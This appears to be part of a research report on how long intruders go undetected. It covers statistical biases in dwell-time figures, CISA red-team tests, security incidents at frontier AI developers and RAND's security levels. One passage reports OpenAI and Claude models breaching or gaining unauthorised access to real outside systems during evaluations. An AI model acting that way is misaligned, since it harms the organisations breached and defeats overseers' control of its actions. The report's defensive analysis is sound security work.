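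Length bias is strong only when intrusions vary a lot in length. If every intrusion lasted 100 days, a search would find an average elapsed stay of 50 days, half the true length. If the chance of detection were the same every day, however long the intruder had been there, the bias toward long intrusions would cancel the error from measuring stays before they end, and the search would give the true mean.

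Real breaches vary enough in how long they go unidentified for length bias to have a large effect. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (Xu and Nguyen, 2022) uses 2,123 notices that organisations filed with California's attorney general from 2012 to 2020. Where the notices gave the necessary dates, organisations had taken a median of 20 days and a mean of 102 days to identify the breach, with a standard deviation of 232 days. With that mean and standard deviation, and assuming breaches began at a steady rate, the formula gives an average age of 315 days for breaches found by a search on a single day, about three times the mean in the notices.

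### Length bias in the espionage figures

Mandiant's yearly statistics resemble the first way of counting because they cover investigations throughout a year. A campaign average resembles the second if most victims were found when defenders learned what to look for. The 393-day average for BRICKSTORM probably falls between the two. Mandiant had been investigating such intrusions for about six months before it told other companies how to search for them, and it has not published how each victim was found.

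Length bias could in principle explain the whole gap between that average and the 122-day median for espionage. Suppose espionage intrusions have a median length of 122 days, about two thirds last between 40 and 372 days, and the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve. The mean length is then 227 days, but intruders found in a search on a single day would already have been present for 393 days on average.

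The ratio between the two figures is weak evidence that BRICKSTORM's users were exceptionally skilled, because a different way of finding the same intrusions could produce it. They may still have been, and their use of unmonitored appliances is a good independent reason to expect long stays.

A big search also distorts the yearly statistics. If every company in the example searched in the middle of a year and found everything, the share of intrusions detected that year that had lasted more than a year would rise from 10% to about 18%. No 1,000-day stay would end in the next 1,000 days, because the search would have removed every intruder already inside. Defenders would seem to have become much better at preventing long stays, when they had only found the existing ones early.

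The share of Mandiant's cases in which intruders stayed longer than a year fell slightly in 2025, so the search for BRICKSTORM had no obvious effect on its caseload that year. Google did not publish its advice on how to search until September, and many of the resulting discoveries may count towards 2026.

### Intrusions nobody has found

Intrusions that nobody ever detects bias the figures the other way. Suppose defenders find 200 of 300 espionage intrusions, and the other 100 all outlast the typical stay. The true median is then the 150th shortest stay of the 300, which is also the 150th shortest of the 200 that defenders found, or the 75th percentile of the observed stays.

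If a share u of all intrusions is never found, the true median is at percentile 50 / (1 − u) of the observed durations. The last column of the table applies this formula to observed durations with a median of 122 days and the same spread as in the espionage example.

| Share never found | Position of the true median among observed stays | Illustrative true median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50th percentile | 122 days |
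| 10% | 56th percentile | About 140 days |
| 20% | 63rd percentile | About 170 days |
| One third | 75th percentile | About 260 days |
| 40% | 83rd percentile | About 360 days |
| Half or more | Beyond the longest observed stay | Cannot be estimated |

Nobody knows which row applies to espionage. The calculation also assumes that undetected intruders stay a long time, but a spy could copy one set of files and leave unnoticed after a week. The adjusted medians are therefore better estimates of how long detection takes than of how long spies keep their access.

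Growth in the number of break-ins also makes long stays look rarer than they are. Suppose break-ins double every year. A three-year stay that ends in 2025 began in 2022, when there were an eighth as many break-ins, while nearly all one-week stays that end in 2025 also began in 2025. The 2025 statistics therefore include only an eighth as many three-year stays as they would if break-ins had always been at their 2025 level. In the example with 10-day and 1,000-day stays, the long ones would fall from 10% of detections to less than 2%. If break-ins halved every year, the long stays would make up about 42%.

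Insurers face a similar problem because they have to set money aside for breaches that have happened but haven't been reported yet. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, used the delays in earlier official notices from eight American states to estimate how many recent breaches were still unreported. With these included, the number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose.

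A rise since 2020 would leave too few long stays in recent samples, but Avanzi and colleagues studied breaches of personal data, and espionage may have followed a different trend. According to *Data breach reporting crisis*, from UNSW Business School's BusinessThink, organisations disclosed 90% of breaches affecting fewer than 250 people within a year, but took up to 18 months to reach a similar level for larger breaches. These delays include the time between detecting a breach and notifying the authorities.

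The insurers' method can correct for late reports but not for breaches that will never be reported, because the delays in past notices contain no information about such breaches.

### Clients and start dates

A response firm's figures can be biased in either direction by which companies call it for help. Companies with capable security teams often stop minor intrusions themselves, so the firm sees too few short stays, which raises its median. The firm also misses some of the longest stays, because companies with hardly any monitoring may never discover the intruders, and this lowers the median.

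Changes in who reports breaches can also create false trends. Avanzi and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether breaches are becoming more common, and attribute this at least partly to inconsistent data collection. New reporting laws, more press coverage and more sources can each make a database grow while the underlying risk stays the same. Changes in Mandiant's mix of clients can similarly distort its trend.

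Expired logs have a more consistent effect, since they make measured stays too short.

| Source of error | Effect on the published figure | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds intrusions in progress | Too high if lengths vary a lot | Campaign averages |
| Some intrusions are never found | Usually too low | Espionage medians |
| Break-ins are becoming more common | Too low | Yearly statistics |
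| Break-ins are becoming rarer | Too high | Yearly statistics |
| Victims handle minor intrusions themselves | Too high | Response firms' medians |
| Unmonitored victims never call for help | Too low | Response firms' medians |
| Logs have expired | Too low | Long stays of every kind |

Nobody has measured the sizes of these errors, so it's unclear how far they cancel out. The errors that make the espionage median too low seem more important, because spies' intrusions are the most likely to last longer than logs are kept or never to be found. Length bias is a greater concern for averages taken after a widely publicised search.

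### Academic estimates of time to detection

Breach notices can be used to check security firms' figures, because the law requires organisations to file them whether or not they hired a security firm. The California notices do not show the improvement that Mandiant reports. Mandiant's overall median fell from 243 days in 2012 to 24 in 2020. In Xu and Nguyen's data, the yearly median was 0 days in 2012, 37.5 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. The yearly mean rose from 69 days in 2012 to 93 in 2020, with no clear pattern.

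The two sources describe very different events. California's notices cover any breach of unencrypted personal information. In nearly three in ten of those with known dates, the organisation identified the breach on the day it occurred, while the insurer Dominion National took 3,140 days. The notices are poor evidence about espionage, but they are some evidence that detection did not improve everywhere as much as it did among Mandiant's clients.

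More than a third of the California notices lacked a date needed to calculate the time to identification. Xu and Nguyen filled these gaps with a copula, a function that describes how two quantities vary together. They fitted it to breaches with complete dates, where a long time to identification usually went with a long time to notification. They then used the known notification times to simulate the missing identification times. This method deals with incomplete notices, but the data still include only breaches that were found.

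*When to Invest in Security* (2017) found much longer detection times in 150 entries from VCDB, a public database of security incidents. Victims discovered 33% of these breaches within 60 days and about 72% within the average time of 198 days. The median is therefore between 60 and 198 days, at least three times California's. Some of the difference may arise because the analysis left out entries that gave only a unit, such as "hours", which could have removed many quick detections.

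Survival analysis is the standard method for data in which some events have not happened yet. Doctors use it to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis when many are still alive at the end of the study. A patient still alive after five years counts as having survived at least five years. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and leaving it out would make the disease seem deadlier than it is.

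The usual technique is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies to the time that known software flaws remain unresolved. To apply it to detection times, an analyst would take each day with a detection and divide the number of intrusions detected that day (d) by the number still undetected and under observation just before (n). The estimated chance that an intrusion stays undetected beyond a given day is the product of (1 − d/n) over all detection days up to and including that day.

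In a hypothetical set of ten tests, attackers break into ten organisations, one per test. Three organisations notice, on days 1, 10 and 40. One test ends undetected on day 30, and the other six end undetected on day 90. The estimated chance that an attacker remains undetected beyond day 40 is 9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7, or about 69%. A firm that counted only the three detections would report a median dwell time of 10 days.

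The estimator can also handle some missing start dates. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) applies it to technical traces of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses, in records that begin on 9 September 2018. Many of the traces were older than the records, so their age was unknown. Investigators with 90 days of logs have the same problem when an intruder is already active on the first day.

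But the estimator needs a list of the intrusions still in progress, and defenders cannot list intrusions they have not noticed. Most research therefore applies survival analysis to related questions. Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues (2017), for example, model the time between successive breaches at an organisation.

Mandiant had a partial list for APT1. With the Kaplan–Meier estimator, it could have used many of the 50 stays it excluded from its average, counting the known length of each as a minimum.

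Studies of zero-days show how much the answer depends on having such a list. For a 2017 study, researchers at the think tank RAND obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws and the programs that exploited them. Some of the flaws were still secret, so the researchers could count those as censored. They estimated that a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. For a 2012 study, Symantec researchers instead searched records from millions of computers for flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. They found 18, and the attacks had lasted 312 days on average.

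RAND's figure starts from the discovery of the flaw, while Symantec's starts from the first attack it could see. The flaws RAND studied also came from a single source. Neither figure measures dwell time, because a company can detect an intruder by their behaviour without knowing how they got in. A long-lived flaw mainly helps a group get back in after being evicted.

### Red-team tests by CISA

In a red-team test, the testers have a full list of the intrusions. CISA runs such tests on American infrastructure operators and government bodies, and has published detailed accounts of a few. A handful of people at the organisation, known as trusted agents, know about the test, but the security team normally does not.

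CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The testers first tried to stay hidden. They emailed seven employees, built rapport with some of them and invited them to online meetings, and two employees ran a malicious file. The testers then took over a domain controller, which let them move between sites. They did not reach the two sensitive systems they had been asked to enter, because a request for a second login factor stopped them at one and they ran out of time for the other.

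The organisation had some strong defences. Testers found no easily exploitable service at more than three million internet addresses and could not crack any of the 610 service account passwords they tried. Yet the security team noticed nothing during this part of the test. The organisation had also not changed the password behind its login tickets for more than a decade, so an intruder who stole it could have forged logins for years.

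The testers then deliberately took 13 actions that should have provoked a response. They sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, created new administrator accounts and locked out existing ones. None of this drew a reaction. CISA writes in its summary that the organisation did not detect the testers at all, but it also lists three reactions. Defenders isolated a computer that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four users reported a simulated ransomware attack.

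### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA's 2023 test of a federal agency comes closest to directly measuring espionage dwell time. It was part of SILENTSHIELD, a programme that imitates a state-backed group over a long period to measure how long such a group could stay. The testers got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email. They took control of the whole Windows network and used its connections to get into other government organisations. After meeting their first objectives, they switched to a wider range of tools, many of them less sophisticated, to attract attention.

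After five months, the testers told the security team about the attack. CISA reports that the team did not appear to be investigating it at that point. Because the test ended the intrusion, five months is a minimum, and the test does not show how much longer the intrusion would have gone undetected.

The agency did detect parts of the intrusion. Its EDR had quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing file, but staff did not review the alerts every day. System administrators investigated strange network activity for weeks without telling the security team. The testers watched them and reinstalled their software under a different name with a new outside address. The agency's forensic staff also wrote a report on the first server break-in, but it did not cover how far the testers had spread.

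The agency's dwell time therefore depends on what counts as detection. It could be very short if an unread alert counts, some weeks or months if an administrator's suspicion counts, or more than five months if the security team has to recognise an intrusion. Published dwell times for real intrusions presumably use a definition close to the last, since an unread alert rarely leads a victim to hire a response firm.

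The test is also a rare check on how accurately investigators date an intrusion. The agency's analysts got the timeline wrong because they trusted the timestamps on the testers' files, which the testers had altered. The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days. The testers left the logs intact to help the investigation, which a real spy would be unlikely to do.

### Tests in which defenders noticed

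Defenders did better in a test of about three months, which CISA described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* in November 2024. The testers got into an infrastructure operator through a web shell that was left over from an earlier security exercise and that the defenders didn't know about. CISA considered the web shell so dangerous that it reported it to the organisation straight away, and the defenders started looking for intruders only after that report.

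Over several weeks, the defenders removed the testers from all but four machines. They found one important server because someone was using its administrator key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. The trusted agents eventually told the defenders to stop blocking the testers so that the exercise could continue. But the defenders missed most of the activity on Windows machines, where the testers had taken over a domain controller about two weeks after entry. The testers also stayed unnoticed for months on old machines without EDR, even though the organisation knew it had been attacked.

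The organisation also reacted when the testers sent out a gigabyte of mock data. A proxy server probably blocked their first attempt, but they then succeeded by sending the data in 100-megabyte pieces. The defenders cut off the connection hours later. Detection within a day would still have been too late to prevent the theft.

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two tests that it had run at the same time with similar methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water utility isolated three infected workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. In the other test, a government organisation never responded, although its security team received alerts. The testers knew this because they were reading the team's email.

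Thousands of false alarms hid the real alerts at the government organisation. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) adds that the organisation's several security teams could not see one another's tools. Analysts dismissed one genuine alert as a false alarm because they could not identify the server's owner. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget.

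These two tests are the best evidence that dwell time depends on the victim as well as the attacker. The comparison is imperfect because the testers phished the government organisation from one of its own email addresses, which staff would find less suspicious.

The utility's 20-minute dwell time may not apply to every kind of intruder. After the utility cut off the testers, its trusted agents let them back in on an ordinary computer to see what would have happened if they had not been cut off. WaterISAC reports that the testers gained full control of the network and reached every employee's cloud email. Defenders noticed them again when they reached a machine bordering the utility's control systems. A spy who had entered through an unmonitored appliance might have read that email for a long time.

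| Organisation tested | Length of test | What defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | 3 months | Nothing while the testers were hiding, then 3 of 13 deliberately noisy actions |
| Federal agency, 2023 | 5 months hidden, then 3 of joint work | Scattered signs, but the security team did not recognise the intrusion |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | About 3 months | Much of the Linux activity after a warning from CISA, little of the Windows activity |
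| Government organisation, published 2026 | Not given in press accounts | Alerts arrived, but nobody responded |
| Water utility, published 2026 | Not given in press accounts | Three infected workstations within 20 minutes |

At three of the five organisations, security software flagged some of the testers' activity, but staff did not follow it up. More monitoring software would not have helped these organisations much without enough people to read the alerts.

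### What a few tests can establish

Three of the five security teams failed to recognise a hidden intruder without help, and a fourth began looking only after a warning. Even if CISA had picked the five organisations at random, three failures would fit a true failure rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 100 tests.

The five organisations CISA tested are not a random sample. Most had asked for a test, perhaps because they took security more seriously than others or already suspected a weakness. CISA also rarely publishes its results, and presumably chooses tests with useful lessons when it does. All five organisations ran infrastructure or public services, so their results may not carry over to a technology company with a large security team.

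A capable spy would be harder to detect than CISA's testers were. The testers had only a few months, so they had to move through the network quickly and risk detection with each move, while a spy with no deadline can wait. CISA also helped defenders at two organisations by warning them about the flaws it had used to get in, which a real intruder would not have done. The testers mostly relied on phishing, known flaws and badly stored passwords, while real espionage groups can use zero-days and hide on appliances.

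The tests are also too short to measure long stays. They can show that an organisation fails to notice an intruder for three or five months, which makes dwell times of that length believable, but not how many such intruders would last for years. If CISA published even just the entry, detection and end dates of every test it has run, researchers could estimate how the chance of detection changes over the first few months, treating tests that ended without detection as censored.

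## What is known about detection at frontier AI developers

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a state-backed group staying for months in a frontier AI developer's network. The closest precedent predates the present industry. In January 2010, four years before it bought DeepMind, Google disclosed that intruders operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. More recent incidents involve employees, contractors, authorised testers and a hacker whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual.

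### Incidents at AI developers

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the incident among notable security lapses at AI companies. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker copied details from a forum where employees discussed their work but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they saw no tie to a foreign government.

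The exact dates of entry and detection are not public, but the hacker got in early in the year and executives knew by April, so the dwell time was at most about four months. The public found out about 15 months after the staff did. OpenAI's view of who was responsible may be right, but investigators often cannot tell a lone data thief from a spy.

Google took much longer to detect theft by one of its own employees. According to American prosecutors, a software engineer began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. In early December 2023, Google noticed some later uploads, and the engineer signed a statement saying the files were gone. At the end of that month, the company learned that the engineer had presented a Chinese start-up to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google's investigators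 searched the engineer's past network activity only after learning this, and they found the original uploads about 19 months after the first one. A jury convicted the engineer of economic espionage in January 2026.

As with the North Korean IT workers, the 19 months are not comparable with a hacker's dwell time. But Google has one of the most experienced security teams in the world, and it had the evidence in its own records throughout, though nobody had a reason to look for it.

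In October 2026, American authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The company said the employee had planted the device a few days earlier, according to Kolinichenko's *OpenAI Says a Recording Device Was Found in Its Office* (2026). At that point, OpenAI had no evidence that the employee had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* suggests that this may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm, although the Google engineer was convicted nine months earlier. The charge does not by itself show that a state was involved.

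In Anthropic's best-documented case, a few people at contractors that label data for the company exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to its models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently not flagged the access. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or breached the core networks.

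| Incident | Time before detection | Who noticed | Why it is a poor guide to espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | At most about 4 months | Unpublished | OpenAI saw no link to a state |
| Google engineer, 2022 to 2023 | About 19 months | Google, after learning of the engineer's start-up | An employee with authorised access |
| Anthropic's contractors, 2026 | Up to several weeks | An outsider | Misuse of models, with no breach of core networks |
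| OpenAI recording device, 2026 | A few days | OpenAI | A physical device |

In September 2026, outsiders broke into OpenAI with its permission. They were researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they worked within a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report flaws. The researchers reached internal data, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *White Hat Hackers Breached OpenAI Using Anthropic's Software* (2026).

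If three people could do this, a state group very probably could too. But a bug hunt is a poor measure of detection, because participants normally report a flaw soon after proving it works, so defenders don't have weeks or months to notice anything. A long test like CISA's at the federal agency would be much more informative.

Developers have also had to detect break-ins by their own models. OpenAI models under evaluation breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The firm public date for this breach is OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026, which does not establish how soon anyone noticed it. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. As at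 NXP, an incident at another company prompted the discovery.

Anthropic has had more success detecting spies among its own users. In mid-September 2025, it noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, and got into a few of them. A later report by Anthropic (2026) covers further misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026.

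Those detections provide little evidence about how well Anthropic monitors its own network. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, where automated tools can examine it, but an intruder on a firewall or in an employee's mailbox does not need to send requests to the model.

### Why silence is weak evidence

No long intrusion at a frontier AI developer has been documented, but one could have happened without becoming public yet. Somebody would have to detect it, and then the victim, an investigator or a journalist would have to disclose it, which can take years. The intrusion at NXP began in late 2017, and the public learned of it in November 2023, about six years later. With the same delay, an intrusion that began at an AI developer in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would become public around the end of 2028.

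Companies have only a limited duty to disclose intrusions. The US rule on disclosing material cyber incidents applies to listed companies, and Anthropic became one only in November 2026. California's 2025 law on frontier AI made the theft of model weights reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Incident response firms also rarely name their clients. High-tech companies were the largest group in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and an AI developer could have been among them without outsiders knowing.

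A short calculation shows how much silence should change an estimate. Let p be the estimated probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a state group has spent months inside a given developer. Let q be the chance that such an intrusion would be public by now. If nothing has become public, the revised probability is:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If an intrusion had a 50% chance of being detected, and a detected intrusion had a 50% chance of becoming public, then q is 25%, and the absence of public reports lowers an initial estimate of 50% only to 43%. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

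| Chance that a long intrusion would be public by now | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows p or q. But q is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom, so years of silence should not change anyone's mind about whether a long intrusion is likely.

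A lack of reported intrusions can only lower the estimated likelihood that intruders are present, even if the best spies leave no trace, because a developer with no intruders also has nothing to report.

The case for suspicion has to rest on other evidence, such as which organisations state groups attack and how often they succeed. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, cites CrowdStrike's finding that China-linked hackers were the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year. It also relays a New York Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that suspected Chinese hackers had breached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If the report is right, even organisations with much more experience of foreign spies than any AI developer have failed to keep them out.

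### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the think tank RAND, sets out the usual scale for rating a developer's defences. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights. It also gives a rough idea of the people, time and money behind an attack at each level.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
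|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
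| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 is therefore a large step. It means defending against ten times as many attackers, with ten times the money and with resources that criminals lack, such as legal protection at home and the ability to intercept communications. A developer at SL3 might still stop a weak or careless state group, but it should not expect to stop a skilled one.

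The scale is mainly about prevention. RAND's recommendations include measures that help with detection, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, running insider-threat programmes, and hiring outside testers who imitate realistic attackers. But the levels do not specify how quickly a developer must notice an intruder. An alert helps prevent theft only if it arrives in time for staff to interrupt the transfer of weights, though an alert a week later might still end an intrusion that would otherwise have lasted years.

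The scale also covers only model weights. A developer could keep its weights on an isolated system while a spy read its researchers' messages. Some of what those researchers know is now very sensitive. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, notes that an adversary who obtained the AI companies' recent discoveries about encryption could in theory unlock large amounts of Western data. The companies presumably keep such findings in documents and code, which a high rating for weight security would not necessarily cover.

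### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this report either, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security practices, gave the newspaper a similar assessment under her own name, saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what is needed against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who earlier led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, criticised the companies' spending. Mehta quotes her in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps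 Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* as saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments. According to Faisal, the company said that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This objection is reasonable, particularly for detection. Outsiders can study a company's published policies, interview people who have worked there and probe the services it exposes to the internet. They can't easily see which machines send logs to a central store, how long the company keeps those logs or whether anyone reads the alerts. These factors determined whether defenders noticed CISA's testers.

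The objection matters less for state attackers, because even if a full inspection raised both companies to a solid SL3, they still could not reliably stop most state operations, according to the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the industry at roughly SL3. The Washington Times (2024) had already reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers and found some of the companies' protections against espionage very poor.

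Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. Mehta reports that these measures could slow model development, which may be why the companies have not gone further. The measures would probably also help with detection, because an unexpected connection or login stands out more on an isolated network with few authorised users. But Velvet Ant's intruders lasted nearly a decade in a network with no direct internet connection, so isolation without regular checks is not enough.

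Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help. This could help developers find intruders sooner, because many victims of espionage learn of an intruder from an outsider. An intelligence agency that sees a foreign group handling a developer's files could warn the developer even if the group has left no obvious trace in the developer's network.

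### What developers say about state attackers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, according to Faisal: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together new zero-days. Anthropic considered its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard, and that it is investing heavily to reach it.

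This admission may partly explain the disputed rating. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders. A reviewer could reasonably place the company just below SL3 for that reason alone, without seeing any of its systems.

State groups do not always need the methods that Anthropic excludes. The intruders at Microsoft and NXP started with guessed or leaked passwords. A developer with good basic security might stop or quickly notice such an attempt. A group like UNC5221 would be the hardest case, because it combined at least one zero-day with valid passwords and unmonitored appliances.

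The risk report also has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models. The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by the models, but it could also expose a human intruder who used them to search files or write code. It would do little to expose someone who only read email.

In a filing required before listing its shares, Anthropic told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company and that it expects this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. The filing publicly confirms that a developer has faced attempts like those of the North Korean IT workers, although in the quoted passage Anthropic does not attribute the attempts to any country or disclose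 whether anyone got a job.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring of security logs and for staff on call at all hours. If OpenAI has put this into practice, it has avoided one of the failings at the federal agency that CISA tested, where staff did not review alerts every day, but its staff still cannot respond to activity on machines that produce no logs.

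Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well models with particular dangerous abilities should be protected. These recommendations are goals and do not show which level the company has reached. Google has long defended itself against Chinese intruders, and its AI models presumably benefit from that experience. The engineer's uploads show that experience with hackers does not automatically help a company detect misconduct by its own employees.

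Much of the recent security spending that developers have made public is on people and buildings. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", while Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These measures make it harder to plant a recording device or enter a meeting without permission. An intruder working from another country through a VPN gateway would perhaps encounter only the monitoring of staff accounts, which could flag a stolen login if it were used in ways unusual for its owner.

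## Estimating how long a rival could keep watching an AI developer

An intruder who stays for four months sees more at a company that launches a product every month than at one that launches every three years. Frontier AI developers work at the faster pace. Anthropic announces the date of each model launch, so we can count how many launches would have fallen within stays of different lengths.

### Model launches during a stay

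The table counts launches in three periods ending on 5 December 2026. The periods match, in length, Mandiant's 2025 median for all intrusions, its 2025 median for espionage and the BRICKSTORM average. The launch dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), except the date for Fable 5.2, which the company announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

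| Length of stay | First day | Launches | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 22 November 2026 | 0 | None |
| 122 days | 6 August 2026 | 5 | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
| 393 days | 8 November 2025 | 13 | The five above, plus Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 |

Anthropic launches each version of Fable together with a version of Mythos, and the table counts each pair once because both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which had no general release. Anthropic revealed it in April 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, and including it would raise the longest count to 14. Haiku 5.5 is a small model and several others are upgrades, so a stricter definition of a major release would give lower counts.

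The zero for the shortest stay is typical, since 57% of all the 14-day windows within those 393 days contained no launch. Every 122-day window contained at least two. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the company's current and retired models, also has Fable 5.2 and its Mythos twin as its newest entries.

Launch dates understate what a spy could see, because a company works on a model for months before launching it. On 25 November, in the middle of the fortnight without launches, the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times relayed an unconfirmed report that some users were already trying an unreleased model (*Claude Opus 5.6 Reportedly in Secret Testing*, 2026). If the report is right, an intruder who arrived on 22 November could have found files and messages about that model. But an intruder with access only to a firewall or one employee's mailbox might learn nothing about most of the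 13 models.

### The share of time an intruder is present

A state that loses its access can try to break in again, so the length of one stay does not show how much of the time it would be watching. Suppose a group breaks in, stays until the developer removes it, and after a while breaks in again. Let D be the mean length of its stays and G the mean gap between the end of one stay and the start of the next. Over many rounds, the share of time the group is inside is:

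D / (D + G)

The table gives the result for several values of each. The 227-day row uses the mean from the earlier illustration in which the median espionage stay was 122 days.

| Mean stay (D) | Gap of 90 days | Gap of 730 days | Gap of 1,825 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| 227 days | 72% | 24% | 11% |
| 393 days | 81% | 35% | 18% |
| 1,000 days | 92% | 58% | 35% |

The gaps are assumptions, because response firms publish how long intruders stayed but not how long a group needed to get back into a company that had removed it. A gap of 730 days, or two years, is a guess at how long a determined group might take against a developer that has just improved its defences. The formula also assumes that the group always gets back in eventually. If a developer kept the group out for good, the share would fall towards zero.

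D has to be a mean, because the formula depends on the total time spent inside. If a group makes three stays of 10, 20 and 1,000 days, each followed by a gap of 730 days, it is inside for 1,030 of 3,220 days, or 32% of the time. Using the median stay of 20 days in the formula would give less than 3%. Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage therefore can't be used for D, and Mandiant does not publish the mean.

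The BRICKSTORM average is apparently a mean, but it may overstate D because of length bias. In the earlier illustration, stays with a true mean of 227 days produced an average of 393 days. Correcting for a bias of that size would lower the share from 35% to 24%, assuming a two-year gap. However, D should also include the weeks or months between detection and eviction, which dwell time leaves out, and this would raise the estimate.

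Failed evictions considerably shorten G, the mean gap between an eviction and the intruders' return. The intruders that Volexity removed were back within days. If intruders returned a week after half of all evictions and two years after the other half, the mean gap would be about 369 days. A group with a mean stay of 393 days would then be inside the network 52% of the time.

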